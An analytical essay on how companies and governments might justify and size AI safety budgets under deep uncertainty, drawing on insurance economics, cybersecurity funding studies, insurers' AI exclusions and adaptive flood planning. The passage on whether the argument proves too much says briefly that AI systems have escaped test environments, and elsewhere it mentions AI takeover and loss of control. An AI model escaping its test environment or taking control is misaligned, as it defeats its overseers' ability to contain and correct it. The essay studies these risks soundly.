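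The first part is less certain. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) notes that more intelligent models could avoid failures more easily and act more safely. *Safetywashing* (2024) replies that some problems disappear as models improve, while others get worse or appear for the first time.

For misuse, even the long-run direction is open to debate. Régis and her co-authors say we may know that AI can help with some cyberattacks without knowing how much more frequent or severe attacks will become. But better tools also help defenders, as Narayanan and Kapoor argue in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. Automated programs that anyone can download have for years found software flaws faster than any human. Defenders gained the most from them, partly because they have deeper access to the systems they test. The early internet was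 still hard for defenders, since 15-year-olds could take down major shopping sites, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to bring similar trouble.

A hedge argument can hold even if AI does more good than harm overall, because it requires a plausible way for capable AI to cause a very large loss. Similarly, people insure houses with gas stoves against fire without thinking that the stoves are bad.

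### How safety spending can backfire

The second claim is weaker, partly because safety research can make AI more capable. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* gives the example of training models on "human values", which in practice often means users' preferences. Users prefer smarter models, so this training can make models smarter. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) suggests more broadly that solving alignment problems may advance capabilities, because companies cannot make good use of uncontrollable systems in research or products. Automating research may not help either. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) warns that safety may be harder to speed up than capabilities because it is harder to measure.

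An ordinary programme probably has only a small effect of this kind. In Gan's reference case, a company puts 50% of its computing power into capability research and 5% into safety. If a fifth of the safety work also counted as capability research, it would add 2% to the capability effort. If development sped up in proportion, an 18-month development period would end about 11 days early. But a single widely copied method could matter far more than its share of computing power, and preference training may be one such method.

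Companies can also respond to safer systems by taking more risks, as drivers of safer cars may drive faster. GovAI's *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* describes a hypothetical breakthrough that lets every developer align many, but not all, AI systems with little loss of performance. *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* concludes from the underlying model that technical research alone may not be enough. Suppose the director's programme makes each use of the company's AI a tenth less dangerous. The total risk stays the same if the company then allows a ninth more use, and rises by 12.5% if it allows a quarter more.

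Funding the more careful company doesn't always make AI safer. In the model of competing developers in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023), subsidizing a developer that is much more safety-conscious than its rivals often improves safety, but subsidizing one that is only slightly more safety-conscious can often reduce it.

False confidence is a separate danger. Before releasing a model, companies rely heavily on tests of what it can do, but *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) argues that these tests have limited power to predict harm, which also depends on how many people use the model and how they use it. *Safetywashing* argues that work by safety teams or famous safety researchers often gets the label "safety" by default, whether or not it improves safety more than general progress would have.

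Suppose a company thinks a new system has a 10% chance of being dangerous, and it releases systems only when that chance is below 2%. Without a test, it wouldn't release the system. With a test that it believes catches 90% of dangerous systems, a pass lowers its estimate to 1.1%, so it releases the system. If the test really catches only half, the chance after a pass is 5.3%, and using the test has raised the chance of releasing a dangerous system from zero to 5%. For a company that would have released the system anyway, the same test lowers that chance from 10% to 5%. Whether testing helps therefore depends on what the company would have done without the test and whether it knows how many dangerous systems the test misses.

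Some safety money also pays to campaign for new rules or enforce them. The best published case against such spending is in the Knight essay, where Narayanan and Kapoor argue that strict limits on who may have powerful AI would keep growing. Enriched uranium is a physical bottleneck for nuclear weapons, and AI has no equivalent. Rivals can match leading models within months, so a government that wanted to keep dangerous capabilities from spreading would need to license new models and restrict both published weights and paid access. The next powerful technology would bring calls for the same limits. As they recall, the American government once restricted the export of encryption software and criminally investigated a programmer who released some, but encryption later became the basis of online banking.

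This argument is about restrictions, so it does not count against the director's laboratory research. It also does not show that concentrated power would be worse than the disasters the rules are meant to prevent. The authors consider voluntary testing a mild measure and accept that limiting access might help in the short run. But the experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* expected centralised power to be one of the dangers that outlast pragmatic measures, so a strict rule could reduce one risk on their list and increase another.

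### Uncertainty about the means

The economist Tyler Cowen raised a similar problem for climate policy in a May 2017 Marginal Revolution post, *What is the relevant uncertainty for climate change policy?* He agreed with people who said uncertainty about the damage strengthens the case for action, as it does for buying insurance. But he thought the more important uncertainty was whether the policies would work.

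Cowen described a future in which the Democrats win every branch of government and pass a carbon tax. Solar power's share rises by ten percentage points, but nuclear plants close and fracking becomes cheaper. China cuts its soot more than its carbon, and India's emissions keep rising. The tax causes a mild recession, environmentalism loses support and the planet keeps warming. He considered something like this the most likely outcome, but still favoured trying remedies immediately, "if only out of non-complacency or perhaps just desperation".

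His objection still leaves a case for acting, but uncertainty supports that case less than it seems to. Greater uncertainty about the damage can make a working remedy more valuable, but uncertainty about the remedy's effect matters only if it changes the average effect. If a programme is equally likely to remove a tenth of the risk or none of it, the board should value it as if it were certain to remove a twentieth.

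The same reasoning shows how sure the director needs to be about direction. Let q be the chance that the programme raises the risk by a tenth instead of lowering it by a tenth. With the first draft's expected loss of $2 billion, the programme is worth

> $200 million × (1 − 2q)

The programme covers its $50 million cost if q is below 37.5%. Under the second draft's most pessimistic estimate, an expected loss of $40 billion, q can be as high as 49.4%. A larger expected loss moves this limit closer to 50% but never past it. The programme can therefore be worth funding even if the board is very unsure whether the research will help, provided that help is more likely than equal harm. If harm is more likely, a larger expected loss makes the programme a worse investment.

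### Why cautious people may refuse prevention

Risk aversion raises demand for insurance, but it does not necessarily raise demand for prevention, even when prevention is certain to lower the risk. The warehouse owner's hesitation over new wiring was an example. The theory goes back to work by the economists Isaac Ehrlich and Gary Becker in 1972.

Suppose someone has $100,000 and a 20% chance of losing $90,000 of it. Full insurance costs $25,000. Prevention costs $5,000 and halves the chance of the loss. The table gives the certain sum that each choice is worth to people with different degrees of risk aversion:

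| Risk aversion | Do nothing | Buy insurance | Buy prevention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (cares only about the average) | $82,000 | $75,000 | $86,000 |
| 1 | $63,100 | $75,000 | $70,800 |
| 2 | $35,700 | $75,000 | $33,900 |

The person who cares only about the average buys prevention and refuses insurance. The most cautious person is eager to buy insurance but would rather do nothing than pay for prevention alone, even though prevention costs $5,000 and saves $9,000 on average. This is because, if the loss happens anyway, a person who paid for prevention is left with $5,000 instead of $10,000.

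Later work supports the general point. *Optimal prevention with possibilistic and mixed background risk* (2017) recounts Georges Dionne and Louis Eeckhoudt's finding that greater risk aversion can either increase or decrease prevention. *The Family of Alpha,[a,b] Stochastic Orders* (2019) gives conditions under which a risk-averse person spends less on prevention even though spending more would pay on average.

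Ehrlich and Becker also found that insurance and prevention can be complements, according to *Self-protection and insurance demand with convex premium principles* (2024). If the insurer in the example halves its premium when the risk halves, a person who buys both insurance and prevention keeps $82,500 whatever happens. Even the most cautious person now pays for prevention. A company that could insure against AI disasters at a price that reflected its safety work would have the same incentive.

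For the director's request, the effect is small unless a disaster would leave the company so poor that it missed the $50 million. The effect matters more for a start-up, or for a country spending several per cent of GDP. It disappears for extinction, since nobody would be left to miss the money. But "we are cautious people, so we should pay" is a weak argument for preventing disasters that a company survives.

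### Does the argument prove too much?

A critic could also accept everything the director says and then ask for $50 million to guard against an alien invasion. Nobody knows how likely an invasion is, it could be extremely harmful, and the amount requested is capped. If the hedge argument works for AI, it seems to work for any disaster someone can imagine.

Requiring some minimum of evidence answers much of this. Without evidence, people can't even tell the direction of the effect, because for every story in which a defence programme saves the Earth, somebody can invent one in which it provokes the attack. But AI systems have got out of test environments, and these are small, observed cases of the failure that people fear on a larger scale. How much evidence to require depends on what the money pays for. Narayanan and Kapoor want stronger justification for restrictions based on anticipated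 harms, particularly when less restrictive options exist. A research grant restricts nobody, so it should need less evidence. But requiring any evidence brings back the minimum probability that a hedge argument needs.

A cap on the cost of each request protects the board from one bad request but not from many. The director asks for half a per cent of the company's computing budget, and 200 requests of that size would use all of it. The board therefore also needs a cap on the total and a way to choose among the requests.

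Comparing uses of the money is the most convincing reply, and it sometimes needs no forecast. Suppose one programme removes 10% of the risk of an AI disaster for $50 million, and another removes 5% of it for $10 million. The second removes two and a half times as much risk per dollar, whether the chance of disaster is 1% or 20%. The probability cancels out because both programmes address the same disaster, but it matters when the board compares AI with pandemics or bank failures. A hedge argument is therefore a better guide to spending a safety budget than to deciding how large it should be.

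### Spending that helps whatever the size of the risk

Some measures may avoid these difficulties by being useful even if AI turns out to be fairly harmless. Régis and her co-authors describe a *Short Guide to Managing AI Risks for Policymakers*, which three researchers produced with support from Mila, an AI institute in Montreal. It proposes that governments focus less on predicting harms and more on resilience, which means reducing vulnerabilities, limiting how far harm spreads and staying able to adapt. A hospital could do all three by keeping offline backups, separating its networks and training staff to work without computers.

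The need is growing as more organisations depend on AI. Régis and her co-authors report that the share of firms in OECD countries using AI rose from 8.7% in 2023 to 20.2% in 2025. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warn in *Load-Bearing* that American critical infrastructure is adopting AI faster than anyone can guard against the risks.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call resilience the most neglected defence and want it to become central. They favour a broad range of defences, with alignment only one of them, because they expect highly capable models to stay widely available. This is a good reason where misuse is concerned, since a hospital is still exposed to criminals using another model even if one company aligns its own perfectly. The Knight essay lists suitable measures, such as rewards for people who report software flaws in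 schools and power grids, and better screening of synthetic biology orders, which would help whether or not a biological threat came from AI.

Some kinds of resilience suit only some sizes of risk. Austin ML Journal Club's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), a summary of an earlier essay by Narayanan and Kapoor, divides resilience into four categories. One contains measures that help whatever happens to AI, but another contains measures that depend on AI staying under human control. Offline backups will help a hospital through a cyberattack but do little against an AI system that has taken over the institutions the hospital relies on.

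By the strictest standard, which Narayanan and Kapoor set in 2024, a measure should be helpful on balance even if the risk is negligible. Common kinds of safety spending compare as follows:

| Spending | Benefit if the AI risk is negligible | How it could backfire | Meets the standard? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protecting hospitals and power grids | Fewer ordinary cyberattacks | Poorly chosen equipment adds new flaws | Yes |
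| Screening synthetic biology orders | Harder for anyone to make a pathogen | Delays honest researchers | Yes, if delays are short |
| Training public officials to assess AI | Better decisions about other technology | Officials gain powers they don't need | Usually |
| Testing models before release | Fewer faulty products | False confidence | If the company knows what the tests miss |
| Alignment research useful in products | More reliable products | Faster progress in capabilities | Often, but the backfire risk is high |
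| Alignment research with no other use | Almost none | Companies take more risks | No |
| Strict licences for powerful models | Almost none | Concentrated power | No |

Winter and Bullock argue in *Radical Optionality* that governments cannot wait for transformative AI to arrive before they start building public institutions, because these take a long time to build. They address people who already think such AI is possible, but trained officials would still have other work if it never came.

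The measures that pass most easily need a hedge argument least. A hospital should have backups because criminals already attack hospitals. Governments have neglected such work for other reasons. Narayanan and Kapoor point to the many agencies that have to cooperate and the many points at which somebody can block a decision. Alignment research with no other use does need the hedge argument, and in that case the board has to believe that the danger is more than negligible.

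The director could try to meet the strict standard by promising that the research will also make the company's products more reliable. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) says that a design choice may sometimes improve both safety and performance, but that developers will probably face trade-offs between the two. A project that earns more through better products is also more likely to speed up capabilities. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* recommends that researchers report a project's effects on safety and general capabilities together, which would let the board see how much of its $50 million it is spending on each.

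## How do companies decide about rare, large losses?

Real executives seldom compare probabilities, costs and regrets as an economist would, or as the imaginary board has so far. In *Managerial Perspectives on Risk and Risk Taking*, March and Shapira (1987) compared studies of managers with decision theory and found three main differences. Managers respond very little to estimates of how likely an outcome is. Their choices depend heavily on how much they are focusing on a critical performance target, such as a profit goal. They also distinguish sharply between taking a risk, which they believe skill can control, and gambling.

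Shapira's *Risk Taking* later reported on a survey of 700 managers. They tended to imagine scenarios instead of estimating probabilities, and their wish to stay in control and avoid especially dangerous results strongly influenced what they did. British managers gave similar answers to a large postal questionnaire. When they considered sample business cases, they responded to how the choice was framed and how large the loss could be, but not much to the probabilities.

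If the imaginary board thinks like this, the director loses little by leaving out the disputed 10%. A member who barely distinguishes 2% from 10% won't miss the number, and buying protection against a dangerous result sounds less like gambling than betting on a forecast. But managers who care about the size of a loss need to picture one, and "$5 billion to $200 billion" doesn't describe an event. A page on how the company's AI agents could delete the records of 300 hospitals would suit them better than either draft. Managers who trust their own skill may expect to deal with a misbehaving system when it appears. If $50 million is the difference between meeting and missing a profit goal, managers may refuse to spend it whatever the range of risks. And people who ignore probabilities may pay to prevent a vivid disaster with a one-in-a-billion chance of happening, so their approval would not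 show that the argument was sound.

### What wins money for cybersecurity

Cybersecurity is the closest case to AI safety that researchers have studied in detail. A serious breach can be ruinously expensive, nobody can estimate its probability well, and spending that prevents one has no visible result. The main difference is that hackers attack companies every day, so security staff have far more experience than AI safety researchers do.

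Moore, Dynes and Chang (2015), in *Identifying How Firms Manage Cybersecurity Investment*, interviewed 40 executives, most of them chief information security officers, who run an organisation's defences against hackers. One executive avoids telling his board that there is "a 20% chance of a $20 million breach" within five years, because he doubts the argument works on executives. It is almost the same argument as in the director's first draft, at a thousandth of the scale.

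Only a few of the 40 used a calculated financial return to set priorities. Some boards, especially in finance, still asked for one, but the executives who supplied it did not think it drove the decision. One called the idea "a fallacy". The calculation was more convincing when the savings or losses could be measured. A security chief at a financial firm tested code review for nine months and concluded that catching errors early saved $1–2 million. A retailer's security chief knew that exposing his company's credit card records could bring a $2 million fine. An AI company could make similar calculations for ordinary product failures, but not for a catastrophe that has never happened.

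Frameworks worked better. A framework is a structured account of what a company needs to protect, which defences it has and which it lacks, often based on guidelines from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Security chiefs told Moore and his colleagues that frameworks let them show senior managers where the company stood and how much it would cost to improve. Ruth, Rivera and colleagues (2025), in *Perfect is the Enemy of Good*, heard much the same from 16 American security chiefs in 2023. These chiefs wanted to calculate the expected value of fixing a weakness but couldn't, and they worried that executives would dismiss them as "crying wolf". They had more success when they pointed to gaps in the company's defences than when they listed risks with their likelihoods and impacts.

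The argument here is that a competent company has certain defences and this one does not, which is neither a forecast argument nor a hedge argument. The director could make the same case by listing the safety tests that experts recommend, the ones the company skips and the price of adding each. The weakness is that a framework can record effort without showing that anyone is safer. In one organisation that Moore and colleagues describe, the security team often ignored the ten worst risks in its framework and worked on the eleventh, which the team considered the most important.

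Regulation was the most reliable way to get a project funded. One security chief told Ruth's team that senior managers paid for legal and contractual duties first, and that getting money for anything more meant you were doing a good job. Others began their requests with a legal requirement because "you can't question it". But companies may stop at the legal minimum. Of the four executives who told Moore's team that senior managers did not support them, three relied mainly on compliance to get money.

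Incidents at other companies also helped. In Moore's interviews, 88% of the executives said their budgets had grown, and most attributed their managers' support to well-publicised breaches, especially a recent one at the health insurer Anthem. One, whose budget had nearly doubled, said his company had never refused him money and credited "the hype". The few without support worked for organisations that had not had a recent problem and saw no need to do more than the law required. This pattern is discouraging for AI safety, because the money comes after a disaster, and the worst disasters leave no opportunity to learn from them. Small failures could prompt the same spending before a disaster, if companies disclose them.

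Moore's interviewees ranked "what peers are doing" last among their ways of setting priorities. *Where Are We On Cyber?*, by Opdenbusch, Hielscher and Sasse, draws on interviews in 2021 with 18 board members, executives, security chiefs and consultants from very large British companies. It quotes a security chief who said boards love to see how their company compares with competitors. Both findings can be true, since a security chief chooses the projects while the board mostly approves the total. Some board members avoided technical questions for fear of looking ignorant, and asked instead whether the budget was big enough. One security chief had to explain that he needed less money and more challenging questions. Investors almost never asked about cybersecurity.

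The director may therefore be more persuasive saying "our rivals spend twice as much on safety" than citing any probability. The comparison works only if rivals do spend more, and if companies set their budgets by matching each other, spending can stay low across the whole industry. In Moore's interviews, 46% thought their own organisation spent about the right amount on security, but only 7% thought their peers did, and 64% thought their peers spent too little.

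A board might also doubt that the director can use the money. Two-fifths of Moore's interviewees had faced some resistance to their budgets, often because managers thought the security team could not hire people or finish projects fast enough. At $500,000 per researcher per year, $50 million would employ 100 researchers for a year, so a hiring plan may matter as much as the argument about risk.

All three teams relied on what people remembered and chose to report. IBM sponsored the 2015 interviews and found most of the participants. None of the teams compared arguing from a forecast with arguing for a hedge, so their work shows that calculated probabilities do little to win funding, but not that admitting ignorance works any better.

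### Who bears the loss

A company can also understand a hedge and still reject it because most of the benefit goes to other people. In the second draft, the director says that a disaster could cost from $5 billion to $200 billion, but not who would pay. If the company is worth $100 billion, its shareholders cannot lose more than that, because the law does not make them pay a bankrupt company's debts. They may lose much less if victims cannot prove in court what caused the harm.

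The table gives the value of removing a tenth of the risk. As before, the mild end of the range is a 1% chance of the smaller loss and the grim end is a 20% chance of the larger one. The last column puts 98% of the weight on the mild end.

| Whose losses count | Value at the mild end | Value at the grim end | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone's | $5 million | $4 billion | $85 million |
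| Shareholders', if the company must pay for all the harm | $5 million | $2 billion | $45 million |
| Shareholders', if the company must pay for a quarter of the harm | $1.25 million | $1 billion | $21 million |

The research costs $50 million, so it is worth funding for society but not for the shareholders. Nobody in this example has misjudged the risk, so a better argument would not change the result. Stricter liability could, but only up to the value of everything the company has.

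Delay adds a cost that society may not share. If the programme delays a product by two weeks, and the company loses $10 million in sales each day to a rival, the programme costs the company $190 million instead of $50 million. The break-even probability in the first draft then rises from 2.5% to 9.5%. Most of the lost $140 million goes to the rival, so society loses much less. In Tan's racing model, a company may even deploy a dangerous system because it expects a rival to do so first. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has similarly written that if companies in democracies stopped or slowed down, authoritarian states would carry on.

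AI companies have publicly given both kinds of reason for safety spending. Anthropic made a hedge argument in 2023. It said it did not know how hard the safety problem would be, so it described its research as a portfolio that covered optimistic and pessimistic scenarios. OpenAI made something closer to a forecast argument the same year. It said superintelligence could arrive within the decade, and promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured so far to research on controlling it. OpenAI dissolved the team responsible less than a year later. Two cases cannot show which argument lasts longer, and the public reasons may differ from those that persuaded the people who approved the money.

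### What customers will pay for

Customers give AI companies a more ordinary reason to spend on safety. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models a supplier that sells access to an AI model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use it as a chatbot. A business loses money when its chatbot gives bad legal advice, and it can reduce such accidents by collecting more data for safety training. The supplier can collect data too, which helps every business but is less relevant to each one's needs. If the supplier does not provide enough, a business adds its own until

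> total safety data = (β × b × A ÷ λ)^(1 ÷ (1 + β))

Here b is how much accidents add to the cost of each sale at the lowest level of safety, β is how quickly more data reduces that cost, A is how strongly profit depends on costs, and λ is the price of data. If doubling the data halves the cost of accidents, β is 1 and the formula becomes a square root, so accidents that cost four times as much justify only twice as much data.

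A business with fewer accidents has lower costs and takes customers from its rivals. Since the rivals lose what it gains, competition leads businesses to buy more safety than would maximise their combined profit. With five businesses and a β of 1, Tsoy's formulas give these results:

| Similarity of the products, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical) | Safety data compared with the amount that maximises the businesses' combined profit | Compared with the amount that is best for businesses and customers together |
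|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 20% more | 13% less |
| 0.5 | 53% more | 3% less |
| 0.8 | 91% more | 9% more |

The last column leaves out harm to customers from the accidents. Tsoy adds this harm in an appendix, and including it usually raises the best amount of safety. Including it can lower that amount if much of the harm can't be trained away, because safer chatbots also increase sales, which increases the total number of accidents.

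The supplier, which represents the director's company, has the opposite problem. It pays for all its safety data but recovers only part of the benefit, through fees negotiated separately with each business. Suppose it charges a flat subscription and captures half of the benefit, and that its data must quadruple to become twice as useful. If the businesses also collect their own data, the supplier collects only about a quarter of the data that would maximise everyone's combined profit. The businesses would gain by jointly paying it to collect more, but they don't reach that deal when each negotiates separately.

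A regulator can raise the level of safety in the model with fines, minimum standards or subsidies. Fines and standards reduce profits, and a very strict standard could make the supplier leave the market. Moving part of an existing liability from the businesses to the supplier has no effect, because the supplier recovers the money through higher fees.

Tsoy excludes catastrophic risks. The model applies only when accidents become predictably rarer as training data grows and businesses suffer when accidents happen. A disaster that mostly harms people outside those businesses meets neither condition. The director can therefore expect customers to pay for the part of the programme that makes chatbots more reliable, but commercial pressure may lead researchers to focus on that work instead of the dangers that justified the request.

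### When insurers walk away

In 2026, many insurers became reluctant to cover AI risks. In July, *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) reported that more insurers were asking American state regulators to let them use three standard exclusions for generative AI. Under the broadest, a company's general liability policy does not cover injury, property damage or harms such as defamation when generative AI causes them. By November, these exclusions were spreading through general and professional liability policies, according to *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026).

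Insurers have only partly retreated from covering AI. Rosanes (2026), in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*, described a divided market in which most insurers' policies did not mention AI, leaving customers and insurers to argue about coverage after a loss. Allen (2026), in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, wants the US government to help build a proper market for AI insurance, because companies that cannot insure AI may hesitate to use it.

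Large past losses do not explain insurers' AI exclusions. John Doyle, who runs the insurance broker Marsh, said in October that there had been very few claims and that the industry still needed to understand how AI risks add up across policies (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). Doyle opposes broad exclusions. His colleague Nick Studer argued that AI often just changes an existing risk, and that nobody will be able to separate its part in a loss from the other causes.

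Insurance costs more when losses are likely to happen together, because the insurer needs more money available to pay claims. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies, each with a 1% chance this year of an AI failure that costs $10 million. The expected claims total $100 million. If the failures are independent, $200 million is enough to pay the claims in more than 99.8% of years. But if all the companies use the same AI model and fail together, the insurer has a 1% chance of owing $10 billion. If investors want a return of 5% a year on the money they put at risk, the insurer must charge each company about $105,000 in the first case and about $570,000 in the second, although the expected claim per company is $100,000 in both. An insurer that doesn't know which case it faces, or whether 1% is right, may prefer not to sell the insurance.

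A sceptic on the imaginary board could tell the director that the company should not spend money on a danger that professionals will not insure because they cannot measure it. But an insurer can avoid the risk by declining the business, while an AI company that declines to fund research keeps the risk unless it stops building the system. The lack of insurance makes prevention more valuable to a company that fears a large loss, since it cannot pass the loss to anyone else. The exclusions show that insurers do not trust their own estimates. They are not evidence that AI is especially dangerous, and most of the policies concern ordinary businesses that use AI, not catastrophes.

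### Pricing attacks that never happened

Insurers also stopped covering terrorism after the attacks of 11 September 2001. *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, 2026) describes how the American government brought them back. A law passed in 2002 requires insurers to offer businesses terrorism cover. Insurers pay the first part of any claims, and the government pays most of the rest if an attack is bad enough. The government later recovers much of that money through a charge on premiums, unless the losses are extremely large.

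In 2016 the Treasury added an annual exercise called a data call, in which officials describe an imaginary attack and insurers estimate what it would cost them and the government. In the 2026 scenario, terrorists crash a hijacked cargo plane into data centres in Virginia while malware disables a large cloud provider for up to a week. The Treasury supplies the exact coordinates of the crash, and insurers estimate the property damage, economic losses and disability claims. Estimated losses from another modelled attack, on nuclear power plants, came to more than $240 billion. All but the smallest insurers have had to take part since 2017, and at least 90% respond. The whole programme costs the government $4–7 million a year.

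Carpenter and his co-authors want the government to run a similar exercise for AI catastrophes. Such an exercise would be useful for a hedge argument mainly because insurers estimate how large the loss would be if the attack happened, without having to estimate how likely it is. The director's own range comes from staff who want the money, but a range from several hundred insurers, for precisely described disasters, would be much harder to dismiss. The exercise would also give managers the scenarios that Shapira found they prefer.

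Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, consider writing the scenarios the hardest part of analysing AI risk, because many possible catastrophes are ones no analyst has thought of. They propose a continuing process in which some people invent and refine scenarios and others estimate the costs. The 2026 essay adds that the work would be worthwhile even if the estimates were poor, because people who write down how a disaster could happen also start to think of ways to prevent it.

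The essay's other claims for the exercise are less convincing. It says that estimating losses would play down the least plausible catastrophes and calm exaggerated fears. But an estimate of what an attack would cost doesn't show how plausible the attack is, and a figure of $240 billion could just as easily frighten people. The essay also cites today's healthy market in terrorism insurance. But the government had promised to cover extreme losses 14 years before the first data call, and that promise probably did more than the data calls to bring insurers back. Finally, insurers estimate losses by adding up claims on policies, so they can price a ruined data centre but not human extinction or a permanent loss of control over AI.

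### An insurer that AI companies own

If ordinary insurers will not sell cover, AI companies could insure each other. In *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*, Dattani, Trout and Kvist (2026) propose a mutual insurer, owned by its customers. It would enforce safety standards, have members review each other's incidents and pay for shared safety research. They argue that lawsuits are a poor substitute because courts are slow and most cases end in a settlement that lawyers draft, without an expert investigation of what went wrong.

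Sharing research would make a hedge much easier to justify. If a disaster would cost a company $5 billion, the director's $50 million programme is worth funding only if the chance of disaster is at least 10%. If five companies with the same risk each pay $10 million and all use the results, the programme is worth funding if that chance is at least 2%. This assumes that the research works equally well on every company's systems and that no company minds helping its rivals.

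Sharing losses can also weaken a company's incentive to prevent them. In the director's first draft, the research is worth $200 million to the company. Once five members split every loss equally, the company keeps only $40 million of that benefit, so it would no longer pay $50 million on its own for the research. The other four members gain the remaining $160 million, so they have good reason to insist that the company do the research. Without enforced standards or premiums that fall when a member becomes safer, the mutual could make its members more careless.

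Cybersecurity insurers already make such demands, with mixed results. A security chief interviewed by Ruth and colleagues said an insurer had asked him to confirm that his company dealt with critical weaknesses within 24 hours, which he said nobody can do. AI companies would know better than an outside insurer which demands are realistic. But they would be setting rules for themselves, and might all prefer easy ones.

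A mutual insurer can start without pricing the risk accurately, since it can ask its members for more money after a bad year. But it cannot pay out more than its members have. If their AI systems share a weakness, they could all suffer losses at once, and none could afford to help the others.

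## How do governments budget for dangers they cannot size?

Unlike a mutual insurer, a government can tax and borrow to cover losses far larger than its reserves. It still has to decide how much to spend before anything goes wrong, but it can do so without forecasting a particular disaster.

The simplest method is a contingency reserve, money that a finance ministry keeps for unforeseen emergencies. For years, Mexican law required the government to put at least 0.4% of its budget into disaster funds, whatever the outlook for earthquakes or storms. The director's cap of half a per cent of computing costs works the same way. Such a rule limits how much the government can waste, but 0.4% has no connection to the size of the danger. The United States bases part of its yearly request for disaster relief on average spending in earlier years, but that average doesn't help it budget for a kind of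 disaster that has never happened.

Governments can buy protection in advance through a standing preparedness fund. In 2004 the US Congress set aside $5.6 billion over ten years for Project BioShield, which buys vaccines and treatments for use after a biological, chemical or nuclear attack. Drug companies had little reason to develop medicines for attacks that might never come, unless they knew a buyer would still have money years later. A long commitment could help AI safety in a similar way, because people hesitate to spend years training for a field that may lose its funding.

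Governments can also build in stages, starting with something modest that they can enlarge later. London's flood defences are the best-known example.

### The Thames Estuary plan

After floods in 1953, it took 30 years to plan and build the Thames Barrier and the defences around it, according to *Adapting flood risk management for an uncertain future*. Engineers designed the barrier, a row of movable gates across the river, to last until 2030 and to withstand a flood with a one-in-1,000 chance in any year, as Canada in Changing Climate's *Managing uncertainty in the appraisal of adaptation options for addressing sea-level rise* explains. The Environment Agency, which manages flood risk in England, had to plan what would follow when nobody knew how far the sea would rise by 2100.

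The agency kept several options open rather than building for one forecast of sea level, as a conventional plan would have done. London Climate Change Partnership's *An adaptation pathway in action* (2021) lists four: improving the existing barrier, adding places to store floodwater, building a new barrier, or building a barrier with locks so that ships can pass when the gates close more often. Planners had already dropped options that cost too much, did not work, or caused unacceptable harm to the environment or shipping. They arranged the rest into "pathways", sequences of actions with decision points.

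A decision point depends on how long construction takes. Suppose, with invented figures, that the existing defences can cope with another 60 cm of sea-level rise and that a new barrier takes 30 years to plan and build. The government then has to decide while there is still enough margin to last through construction:

| Speed of sea-level rise | Rise during construction | Decide once the sea has risen by | Years until the decision |
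|---|---|---|---|
| 5 mm a year | 15 cm | 45 cm | 90 |
| 10 mm a year | 30 cm | 30 cm | 30 |
| 15 mm a year | 45 cm | 15 cm | 10 |

Planners can follow this rule without predicting the sea level in 2100, as long as they measure how fast the sea is rising, allow for some acceleration and know how long building takes.

The Environment Agency's *Taking an adaptive approach* sets out a schedule in which staff check the rate of sea-level rise, the condition of the defences and the number of people and homes in the area every five years, and update the whole plan every ten. The government is due to choose an option for the Thames Barrier by 2040 and have it in place by 2070, which allows 30 years, as long as the first barrier took. The ten-year review in 2021 found that sea-level rise had accelerated and that the defences were deteriorating faster. The agency now expects upgrades to take much longer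 than it once thought, and says some defences need raising earlier.

The method changed the decision mainly by separating the cheap early steps from the expensive later one. Until 2035 the main work is to maintain the existing defences and plan their upgrades. Nobody yet has to commit billions of pounds to a new barrier that could prove too small or unnecessary. Later studies made this delay possible by finding that the existing barrier could last well beyond 2030.

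The UK Treasury's manual for judging public spending, the Green Book, has a supplement on climate change, and weADAPT's *Accounting for the Effects of Climate Change* summarises its approach, including real option analysis. A small example shows what this analysis adds. Suppose a low sea wall costs £50 million and a high one costs £90 million. A low wall on extra-wide foundations costs £60 million, and builders can raise it later for £40 million. If p is the chance that the town will eventually need a high wall, and later costs count in full, the average costs in millions of pounds are

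> high wall now: 90
>
> low wall, replaced by a high one if necessary: 50 + 90p
>
> low wall on wide foundations, raised if necessary: 60 + 40p

The wide foundations are the cheapest choice for any p between 20% and 75%. People whose estimates of p differ widely within that range can therefore agree on which wall to build, as a hedge argument requires.

However, few planners have adopted the approach. The Environment Agency's *Accounting for adaptive capacity in FCERM options appraisal*, which covers flood and coastal schemes, found that planners still tended to favour "precautionary approaches", although national policy promoted adaptive ones. One obstacle was the lack of clear methods for valuing flexibility, such as the ability to raise a flood wall later, which is harder to price than the wall itself.

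An AI safety budget could have decision points too. A government might promise to double it once AI agents could complete a certain dangerous task in tests. But the sea rises by millimetres a year, while AI companies release stronger models every few months. If a government needs two years to approve money and hire researchers, it has to act on a sign that appears two years before the danger. With progress this fast, that sign may already have appeared, in which case waiting for a trigger would be almost the same as spending now.

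### One number for Congress

American budget procedure leaves less room for ranges. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimates the cost of nearly every bill that a full committee of Congress approves. CBO (2025) says each estimate covers ten years and gives a specific amount, usually near the middle of the likely outcomes, instead of a range. CBO's director told Congress in 2018 that all budget estimates are uncertain, but "the budget process relies on estimates of specific ...". Charles Manski, the critic of "incredible certitude", commented on a draft of the 2025 explanation. The published version describes six sources of uncertainty but keeps the single figure.

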